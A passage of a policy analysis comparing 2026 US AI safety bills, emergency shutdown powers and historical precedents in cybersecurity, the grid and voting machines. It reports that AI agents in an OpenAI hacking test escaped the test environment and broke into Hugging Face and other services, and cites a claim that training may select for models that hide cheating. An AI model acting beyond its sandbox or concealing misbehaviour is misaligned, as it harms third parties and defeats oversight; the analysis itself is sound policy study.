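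Lieu also disagrees with the FRONTIER Act's sponsors about state laws, since he would reject a federal standard that stopped states from going further. That dispute may be easing, as Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would keep more protective state laws, though she had not released bill text a week later.

### The July break-in under five bills

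The Hugging Face attack shows how differently these measures would work in practice. This comparison assumes that each of five bills, in turn, had been the only new law in force since 2025, that agencies had finished their rules on time, and that OpenAI's models were large enough to be covered. It also assumes that OpenAI acted as it did, tracing the attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was presumably already on sale, and an unreleased model that was mainly responsible.

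Under **Ross's flaw-reporting bill**, OpenAI would not have to report anything. Hugging Face could send NIST a report on 16 July, when it disclosed the attack, but it did not yet know whose model was involved. On the morning of 21 July, a NIST official could add the flaws to the database if OpenAI chose to describe them. Otherwise the official would wait for OpenAI's public announcement later that day. OpenAI would decide whether to preserve its logs, repair the test environment or stop the tests.

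Under Warner's access bill, the NSA would have received GPT-5.6 Sol at least 21 days before its release. Its testers could have removed the safeguards and measured how well the model hacks, much as OpenAI was doing in July, but they would have had no access to the unreleased model. On 21 July the NSA could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol again, if it still had access, and sent OpenAI guidance that the company could ignore. The Attorney General could not have demanded a withdrawal, because OpenAI would have given access on time. OpenAI would have decided whether to report the attack, share the logs and open the unreleased model to testers.

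Under Moran's reporting bill, the warning signs of late May would make a first report due in early June, provided that the company "knows" what one of its teams knows, which OpenAI might dispute. If OpenAI won that argument, the seven-day deadline would run from 20 July to 27 July. The bill also requires Commerce to set a shorter deadline for ongoing dangers. If Commerce had chosen 24 hours, the report would be due by 21 July, and congressional leaders would hear by 23 July.

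OpenAI would probably have to report even if it also claimed that its test was designed to provoke this behaviour. The exception for such tests applies only to the item on evading human control, and Moran's reporting bill has a separate item on dangerous hacking capabilities with no exception for tests.

With a report on 21 July, Commerce could have alerted CISA and the FBI, which could have advised other online services to search their records for the same agents. That would have been a week before OpenAI announced that its models had entered accounts on four of those services. Commerce could have demanded missing details from OpenAI but could not have ordered it to halt the tests, and the same would be true of a report in June. An official might have understood the June warning and spent five weeks urging OpenAI to isolate its test machines properly, but could not have required it to.

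Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's report would be due by 23 July if the attack counted as a "loss of control". Hugging Face could have reported a week earlier through the channel for members of the public. The Commerce Secretary could give an order without waiting for either report.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could suspend OpenAI's internal use of both models on 21 July, after making a preliminary determination that the agents posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also allows restrictions that depend on specified safeguards, so Commerce could instead let the hacking tests continue only on machines with no internet connection. An order served that day would lapse by 4 September unless a final order replaced it. If the Secretary could not show a catastrophic risk, any measure beyond the reporting and audit duties would need OpenAI's consent.

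**The AI Kill Switch Act.** The result under this bill depends on two unclear definitions. OpenAI could argue that the attack happened during "structured testing" and so was not an incident. The company would then not have to report it, and on 21 July Homeland Security could only ask it to cooperate. The department could answer that anything outside the test environment was not part of the test, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not in one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so a court could decide either way.

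If Homeland Security won that argument, OpenAI's report would be due by 4 August. The Secretary could act before then, ordering OpenAI on 21 July to stop running its models and preserve the evidence. OpenAI would then have until 23 July to ask for reconsideration and until 19 September to go to court.

The order might still not cover the model mainly responsible. On the narrower reading of the bill, it could apply only to models that OpenAI offered to others. Homeland Security could then shut down GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting off everyone who used it for ordinary work, but not the unreleased model. On the broader reading, the department could shut down both.

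The sponsors wrote their bill before they knew about the OpenAI incident, which they say it addresses. Their published copy is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. The bill still contained the testing exclusion when they introduced it ten days later. Two short amendments could fix both problems, one by covering models that a company uses only internally and the other by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

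## Do planning laws lead to emergency powers or take their place?

No AI bill with a power to stop a model has won a vote, while several bills that set up voluntary measures have. Some people who want stronger law regard the voluntary measures as the first stage of a system that could later include shutdown orders. Others expect Congress to pass a modest law, announce that it has dealt with AI and move on. A separate group thinks the country needs neither planning laws nor shutdown powers, because existing law already makes companies liable for the damage they cause.

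### What an emergency order would need

A power to suspend AI models would have been no use during the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody knew whose agents were responsible. Even if the company had been identified, the Commerce Secretary would have needed a legal definition that covered the attack, someone able to read the agents' logs and judge whether a milder order would be enough, and a way to check that the company had obeyed. Officials can't assemble all this in a few hours, but reporting duties, registers, agreed definitions and trained testers would provide it in advance. This is the best argument for seeing planning bills as groundwork for emergency powers.

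Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how planning requirements could support emergency powers. It would require a large developer to give the Commerce Department three contacts, the first responsible for receiving inquiries. If a licensed auditor found that its earlier approval of a company's safeguards no longer held, it would have seven days to report this and to assess whether the problem threatened an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could also order an extra assessment after an incident. A Secretary considering a suspension would then have a recent technical opinion and a contact at the company.

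Even that bill lacks some of these links. As *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, only the auditors must report an imminent danger to the Secretary, and they would watch roughly five companies. The power to suspend covers every frontier developer, so the Under Secretary could receive a worrying report from a smaller one and not pass it on to the Secretary. The bill provides no money for the Under Secretary's work.

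The same post gives a reason to start collecting records soon. Today's models don't hide their cheating well. Developers can train only against the misbehaviour they detect, so over time they may select for models whose misbehaviour is harder to detect. If that is right, an incident database that opens in 2030 could contain fewer reports than one that opens in 2027, even if models had become no safer.

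Trahan, who called her reporting proposal a start, holds the groundwork view most openly. Hawley and Blumenthal share it in part, since their bill would order a plan for permanent oversight. Several sponsors have also proposed stricter measures over time, including Warner, who moved from a voluntary database to fines for withholding a model. According to Johnson, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress at the House Oversight Committee's hearing on 2 December 2026 to require tests for dangerous hacking abilities before release, reports of serious incidents to federal regulators, and access for independent evaluators, who would also monitor how fast the laboratories' work was advancing. None of these measures would let an official shut down a model, but all of them would be useful to an official who had that power.

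### What Congress could give away

A modest law can reduce the pressure to pass a stronger one. Members of Congress who have voted for an AI safety act can tell voters that they acted, and committee leaders can move on to other subjects. This effect is plausible but hard to prove, because members who lose interest rarely say so.

The argument about bargaining is easier to check. AI companies want one set of federal rules instead of many state ones, and an override of state law is probably the most valuable thing Congress can offer them. If Congress grants the override in exchange for reports and audits, it will have little left to offer when it later wants a power to suspend models. The companies would also have less to fear from delay, since no state could tighten its own rules in the meantime.

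Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that she objects to the Great American AI Act's limit on state laws. Brad Carson and Brendan Steinhauser also object to it.

All three of their groups signed the 16 September 2026 letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The 20 organisations that signed range from the consumer group Public Citizen to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. The five individual signatories include Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the state laws that the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace. The signatories ask Congress for binding standards and audits, and ask it not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They do not ask for a shutdown power, so they seem more worried about losing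 ordinary regulation than about lacking an emergency power.

In its own proposals, Americans for Responsible Innovation insists that government have authority to act when private auditing fails, and writes that no arrangement of private auditors "can ever substitute for that authority". Yet the group also endorsed LaHood's playbook bill, which gave officials no authority over companies. The two positions are consistent if the group objects to weak bills only when they take something away. The playbook bill would have displaced no state law and given up no bargaining leverage, so its supporters lost nothing by accepting it. Some planning bills may therefore lay the groundwork for emergency powers while others take their place.

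Supporters of a national rule argue that it need not weaken safety. Dean Ball, who worked on the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, argues in the findings of his draft statute that differing state rules on developers fragment safety practices and burden startups and open-source projects. His draft would leave states their authority over how people use AI and over consumer protection, contract and criminal law. The argument about fragmentation is reasonable, but a national rule helps safety only if the federal duties are at least as good as the state ones and last as long as the ban on state law.

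A weak federal test could also give false comfort. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on how many staff CAISI had. Customers might assume that the government had checked a model when CAISI had run out of time.

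### The case for existing law

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute urged Congress at the December hearing to "put our existing laws to work". He meant the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive companies and the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Representative Eric Burlison pointed to laws against hacking, fraud and theft.

Liability has advantages over a regulator's list. A duty of reasonable care applies to small laboratories as well as large ones, and to internal tests as well as products, without anyone having to define a frontier model. It can also help prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. And it gives officials no power to use against a company the White House dislikes. Such misuse is a fair worry after the government's treatment of Anthropic. The accord that six company leaders signed in September also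 relies on companies to act responsibly, but without a court to enforce it.

But liability does little about break-ins that the victims never notice. It is also weak against the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company can't compensate thousands of victims, and a company that might go bankrupt anyway has less reason to fear an even bigger loss. Hawley, a Republican who favours liability, has proposed rewriting the hacking law for AI agents, which suggests he thinks existing law leaves gaps.

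Planning laws could make it easier to hold developers liable for harm. Courts decide whether a developer was careless by comparing its conduct with a standard, and a federal playbook or an agreed scale for rating AI flaws would provide one. A victim could also cite a public database entry as evidence that the developer should have known about a weakness. The planning bills might then lead to more lawsuits rather than to emergency powers. Moran's reporting bill would limit this effect by preventing anyone from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it.

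The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability as the backstop for a system in which officials can't block a model. It wants companies to be liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that follow the rules. Its position shows that someone can support both planning and liability without wanting a shutdown power.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

The one serious attempt by Senate leaders to write an AI safety law drew on all three positions. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, were discussing a "duty of care" for developers. Citing unnamed aides and others close to the talks, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.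 The law would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and would bar states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and Stan noted on 14 September that they had published no text. If the government needed a judge's permission to block a release, the company could presumably launch while the case was pending, but if the government could act immediately, the model would stay off the market while the company sued.

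A power over releases would also not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack, unless the senators wrote it more broadly.

The senators also disagreed about the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said that meaningful legislation would have the national laboratories test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help develop nuclear or biological weapons. Cruz described the bill more narrowly, as dealing with biological and nuclear threats. On that description, the bill might not have covered a model that was dangerous only because it could hack, even though AI agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

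The talks advanced and then stalled within three weeks. Cruz had cancelled a committee session before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. On 10 September Gold reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 16 September the chance of action before the election was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold, and on 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that there would be no committee vote before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated, and Klobuchar was still trying.

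The replacement theory does not explain this failure well. Congress had passed no new AI safety law that summer, so no such law could have relieved the pressure. The White House accord can't have been the main cause either, because Everett and Gold reported the standstill early on 29 September, before the signing. Senators may have known an accord was coming, though. A real disagreement and a short calendar are enough to explain the failure. The House planned to meet for only one week before the election.

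The talks support the bargaining argument. The same draft contained both the power to block models and the limit on state laws, so the negotiators apparently saw them as a trade. If Congress had already passed the limit on state laws in a reporting bill, the senators would have had less to offer in exchange for the power to block models.

The talks also offer some support for the groundwork theory. Thune and Klobuchar's AI bill in the previous Congress would have let companies certify their own compliance with federal standards for the riskiest uses of AI. Less than three years after introducing it, the two senators were discussing a federal power to keep a model off the market.

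### Cybersecurity: voluntary sharing, then compulsory reports

Congress had a similar argument about ordinary computer security, starting with the strongest proposal. In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the operators of vital systems to take protective measures. Critics called it an internet kill switch. The bill won committee approval but never reached a floor vote. When the sponsors tried again in 2011, they added a clause stating that nobody in the government could shut down the internet.

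They then tried ordinary regulation. The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 at first included compulsory security standards for critical infrastructure. The sponsors made the standards voluntary to win votes, but on 2 August 2012 the bill still got only 52 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which President Obama signed on 18 December 2015 as part of a large spending law, was milder still. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats under its terms. It also forbids federal agencies to require sharing and prevents regulators from using what companies share to regulate their lawful activities. An observer in 2016 might reasonably have concluded that voluntary sharing had permanently taken the place of regulation.

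Six years later Congress made reporting compulsory through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law on 15 March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the change to two crises. The SolarWinds attack came to light in December 2020. In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers, and the company shut down a pipeline that carries much of the East Coast's fuel.

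Much of the idea for a national incident reporting law came from planners, but it took crises to win enough votes for it. A commission that Congress set up in the fiscal 2019 defence act recommended such a law in March 2020, nine months before the SolarWinds attack was discovered. Even after that attack, negotiators left a reporting requirement out of a later defence act in December 2021. The Senate approved one on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, when members feared Russian attacks on American infrastructure.

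The 2022 act still needs a rule to define which companies must report and what counts as an incident. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It sent a final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 for review, which was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and less work, and a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security added to the delay.

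Congress has not followed with a general shutdown power, nor has it granted the power the Lieberman bill proposed sixteen years ago. If a company fails to report, CISA can ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, and finally ask the Attorney General to go to court. CISA cannot order a private company to disconnect its network.

The government did give orders after the pipeline attack, but under an older law. Within three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration, which had until then relied on voluntary pipeline guidelines, required pipeline companies to report cyber incidents. It used a power to issue urgent security directives that Congress had created in November 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. Officials in an emergency turn to whatever power they already have, as they did again in June 2026 when they used export controls against Anthropic's models.

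The voluntary information-sharing law was due to expire in December 2026, and three dozen business groups asked Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The Great American AI Act would also extend it, according to Roll Call. So companies that like voluntary sharing have not had to give it up in exchange for compulsory reporting, and the two can coexist.

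### The electric grid: emergency orders after decades of planning

The electric grid is the best precedent for the groundwork theory. Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, the president can declare a grid security emergency, and the Energy Secretary can then order power companies to take emergency measures without notice or a hearing. The trigger can be a cyberattack, a physical attack, a geomagnetic storm or an electromagnetic pulse, such as one from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Each order expires after 15 days unless the president makes a new finding.

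Congress added this power on 4 December 2015, after about half a century of planning. A blackout in November 1965 cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada, and in 1968 the power companies formed a reliability council that wrote voluntary standards. The Energy Department later required them to report serious disturbances, and by 2015 the most urgent reports were due within an hour. Expert panels recommended compulsory reliability standards in the late 1990s, but Congress did not agree until August 2005, two years after another blackout affected about 50 million people.

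The 2005 law, section 215, gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission the power to approve and enforce standards written by the council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Experience under that law led the commission to ask Congress for emergency authority. Its chairman, Joseph Kelliher, told Congress in 2008 that the process for writing standards was too slow and too open for an urgent cyber threat. In June 2010 the House passed a bill to grant that authority, but the Senate did not.

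Other planning continued in the meantime. A commission on electromagnetic pulse, which Congress had created in the fiscal 2001 defence act, published reports in 2004 and 2008. From 2011 the reliability corporation ran exercises in which companies and officials rehearsed their response to an attack on the grid. Congress finally granted the emergency power by attaching it to a highway bill that was sure to pass, and gave it to the Energy Secretary instead of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

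A crisis played a smaller part here than in cybersecurity. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 large transformers at a substation in Metcalf, California. The attack made Congress more receptive, but the power company rerouted electricity and avoided a major blackout. The first known cyberattack to cause a power cut struck Ukraine on 23 December 2015, nineteen days after section 215A became law. The law also relies directly on the earlier system, because the Secretary can issue orders to the reliability corporation and to the companies that follow its standards.

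Still, emergency power was easier to grant over the grid than it would be over AI. Power companies were already used to obeying a regulator. Federal officials had also been able to order power plants to run in an emergency since 1935, first at the Federal Power Commission and later at the Energy Department, so Congress was adding to an existing power. Section 215A mostly requires power companies to keep electricity flowing, which they want to do anyway, and lets them recover some of the costs from customers. A shutdown order would force an AI company to stop work it wants to continue.

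Even on the grid, planning did not always lead to action. The highway bill also gave the Energy Department a year to send Congress a plan for a national reserve of spare transformers. In its March 2017 report, the department recommended leaving the job mainly to industry. An Energy Secretary writing the oversight plan in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could likewise recommend leaving AI oversight mainly to industry.

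The department was also slow to prepare to use its new power. The law gave it 180 days to write procedures for emergency orders, but it published them in January 2018, about 19 months late.

### Voting machines: guidelines without a regulator

Federal guidelines for voting machines have stayed voluntary through a crisis. After disputed punch-card ballots delayed the result of the 2000 presidential election, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in October 2002. The act created the Election Assistance Commission, which writes the guidelines and has laboratories test the machines. A state can ignore the guidelines unless its own law adopts them. Section 209 of the act bars the commission from imposing almost any requirement on the states.

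In 2016 Russian hackers probed state election systems and stole data from the Illinois voter registration database. This was the kind of shock that produced compulsory reporting in cybersecurity. In early 2017 the Department of Homeland Security classified election systems as critical infrastructure, which allowed it to offer more help but not to give orders. In March 2018 Congress provided $380 million through the same commission for states to improve their systems, but it did not lift the ban on requirements. That August a committee called off its planned vote on a bipartisan security bill that Klobuchar co-sponsored, and the bill never passed.

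Part of the explanation is that the Constitution gives the states the main responsibility for running elections, and many state officials opposed federal control. AI developers have no comparable constitutional protection. But the case shows that a planning agency can last for decades and receive more money without gaining more power, even after an attack on the systems it advises on.

### The timing of the July bills

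The AI bills with halt authority look at first like another response to a crisis. Representatives introduced both the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and Politico linked the AI Kill Switch Act to the disclosure OpenAI had made days earlier.

The dates of the texts suggest otherwise. Lieu and Moran's draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure. The published text of the FRONTIER Act is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, the morning after OpenAI took responsibility. Its emergency section contains two kinds of order, a hearing procedure, a route of appeal and criminal penalties, which would have been hard to write overnight. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also describes the bill as the result of seven weeks of work on the June draft rather than a rushed response.

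The sponsors could have started on the emergency section after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, or after the government used export controls against Anthropic in June. The attack therefore probably influenced when they introduced the bill more than what it contained. The pattern was similar in cybersecurity, where the idea came first and the crisis created an opening. Unlike in cybersecurity, though, the crisis has so far not produced the votes to pass the bill.

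The Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-industry think tank, attacked Senator Blackburn's draft partly because it called for a study of nationalisation. But it has written favourably about the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency authority it describes as unique. The think tank may have found a narrow power with a clear trigger easier to accept than an open-ended study of stronger options. If other groups react the same way, planning laws are not always easier to pass than emergency powers.

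### How far the precedents go

These histories rule out the extreme versions of both theories, that a planning law prevents Congress from granting an emergency power later and that it makes such a power inevitable. After passing planning laws, Congress granted an emergency power for the grid but not for voting machines or cybersecurity.

These cases don't show how likely either outcome is. People remember voluntary laws that grew into something stronger and forget the many reports and task forces that produced no further action, so any short list of examples will probably overstate how often voluntary measures lead to stronger ones. The cases also overlap. Congress passed the emergency power over the grid and the voluntary cybersecurity law within two weeks of each other in December 2015, and the same fears about foreign hackers influenced both.

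It is even harder to know what would have happened without the planning law. Showing that the 2015 cybersecurity law replaced something stronger would require identifying a stronger bill that could otherwise have passed. The obvious candidate had already failed in 2012, after its sponsors had weakened it. Likewise, nobody has yet shown that an AI shutdown power had the votes to pass in 2026 and lost them because members preferred a database.

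The precedents suggest how long this could take. Congress granted the emergency power over the grid ten years after it made grid standards compulsory. In cybersecurity, more than six years passed between voluntary sharing and compulsory reporting, and the reporting rule is still unfinished over four years later. If Congress passed an AI reporting law in 2027 and followed the grid's timetable, it would grant an emergency power in 2037. Those who support planning laws as groundwork for emergency powers need a reason to expect Congress to move much faster this time. The FRONTIER Act followed the June draft by seven weeks, which is encouraging, but passing a bill takes longer than writing one.

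### Clauses that count as evidence

Some clauses in the AI bills have counterparts in these older laws, which helps in deciding how much weight to give them.

| Clause | Where it appears | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An agency must tell Congress which powers it lacks | Great American AI Act; Warner's S. 5061, for security weaknesses | Groundwork. The grid power followed a regulator's request |
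| Developers must name a contact and report events that could justify an order | FRONTIER Act | Groundwork, because a later order could rely on both |
| Agencies may not use reports to punish the company that sent them | Moran's reporting bill | Little. The 2015 cybersecurity law had a similar limit, and compulsory reporting followed |
| The agency may not make rules | H.R. 9363 | Replacement. A similar ban has lasted since 2002 for voting machines |
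| A limit on state laws expires with the federal duties | Great American AI Act | Mixed, because companies would have to come back to Congress |
| A limit on state laws has no expiry date | FRONTIER Act | Replacement, unless the federal power is worth the price |
| Officials may raise the thresholds for stricter duties but not lower them | FRONTIER Act | Replacement, since coverage can only shrink without a new law |

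If Congress passes a weak law and then does nothing more, the damage is smaller when states remain free to set stricter rules. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act let states protect their own electricity supply as long as they did not contradict a federal standard, and it expressly allowed New York to require greater reliability. Congress could therefore create a national system for the grid without banning stricter state rules to win the industry's consent. The Help America Vote Act also left states free to do more, but no federal power followed, so a clause of this kind is no guide to what Congress will do next.

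The FRONTIER Act supports both readings because it combines a power to suspend models with a bar on new state duties, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Its emergency section alone would be a clear case of planning duties and emergency powers appearing together. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that nothing ties the bar on state laws to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duty to publish safety reports, for instance as compelled speech, states might still be unable to impose their own. The post says one added sentence would fix this by making the bar depend on the duties that justify it.

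Changes between versions of a bill are better evidence than any single clause, because they show what the sponsors could not keep or felt able to add. The NSA playbook became law without the study of government-run AI development that an earlier version included. Between June and July, the Obernolte–Trahan proposal added a power to suspend models, but no committee has yet had the chance to remove it.
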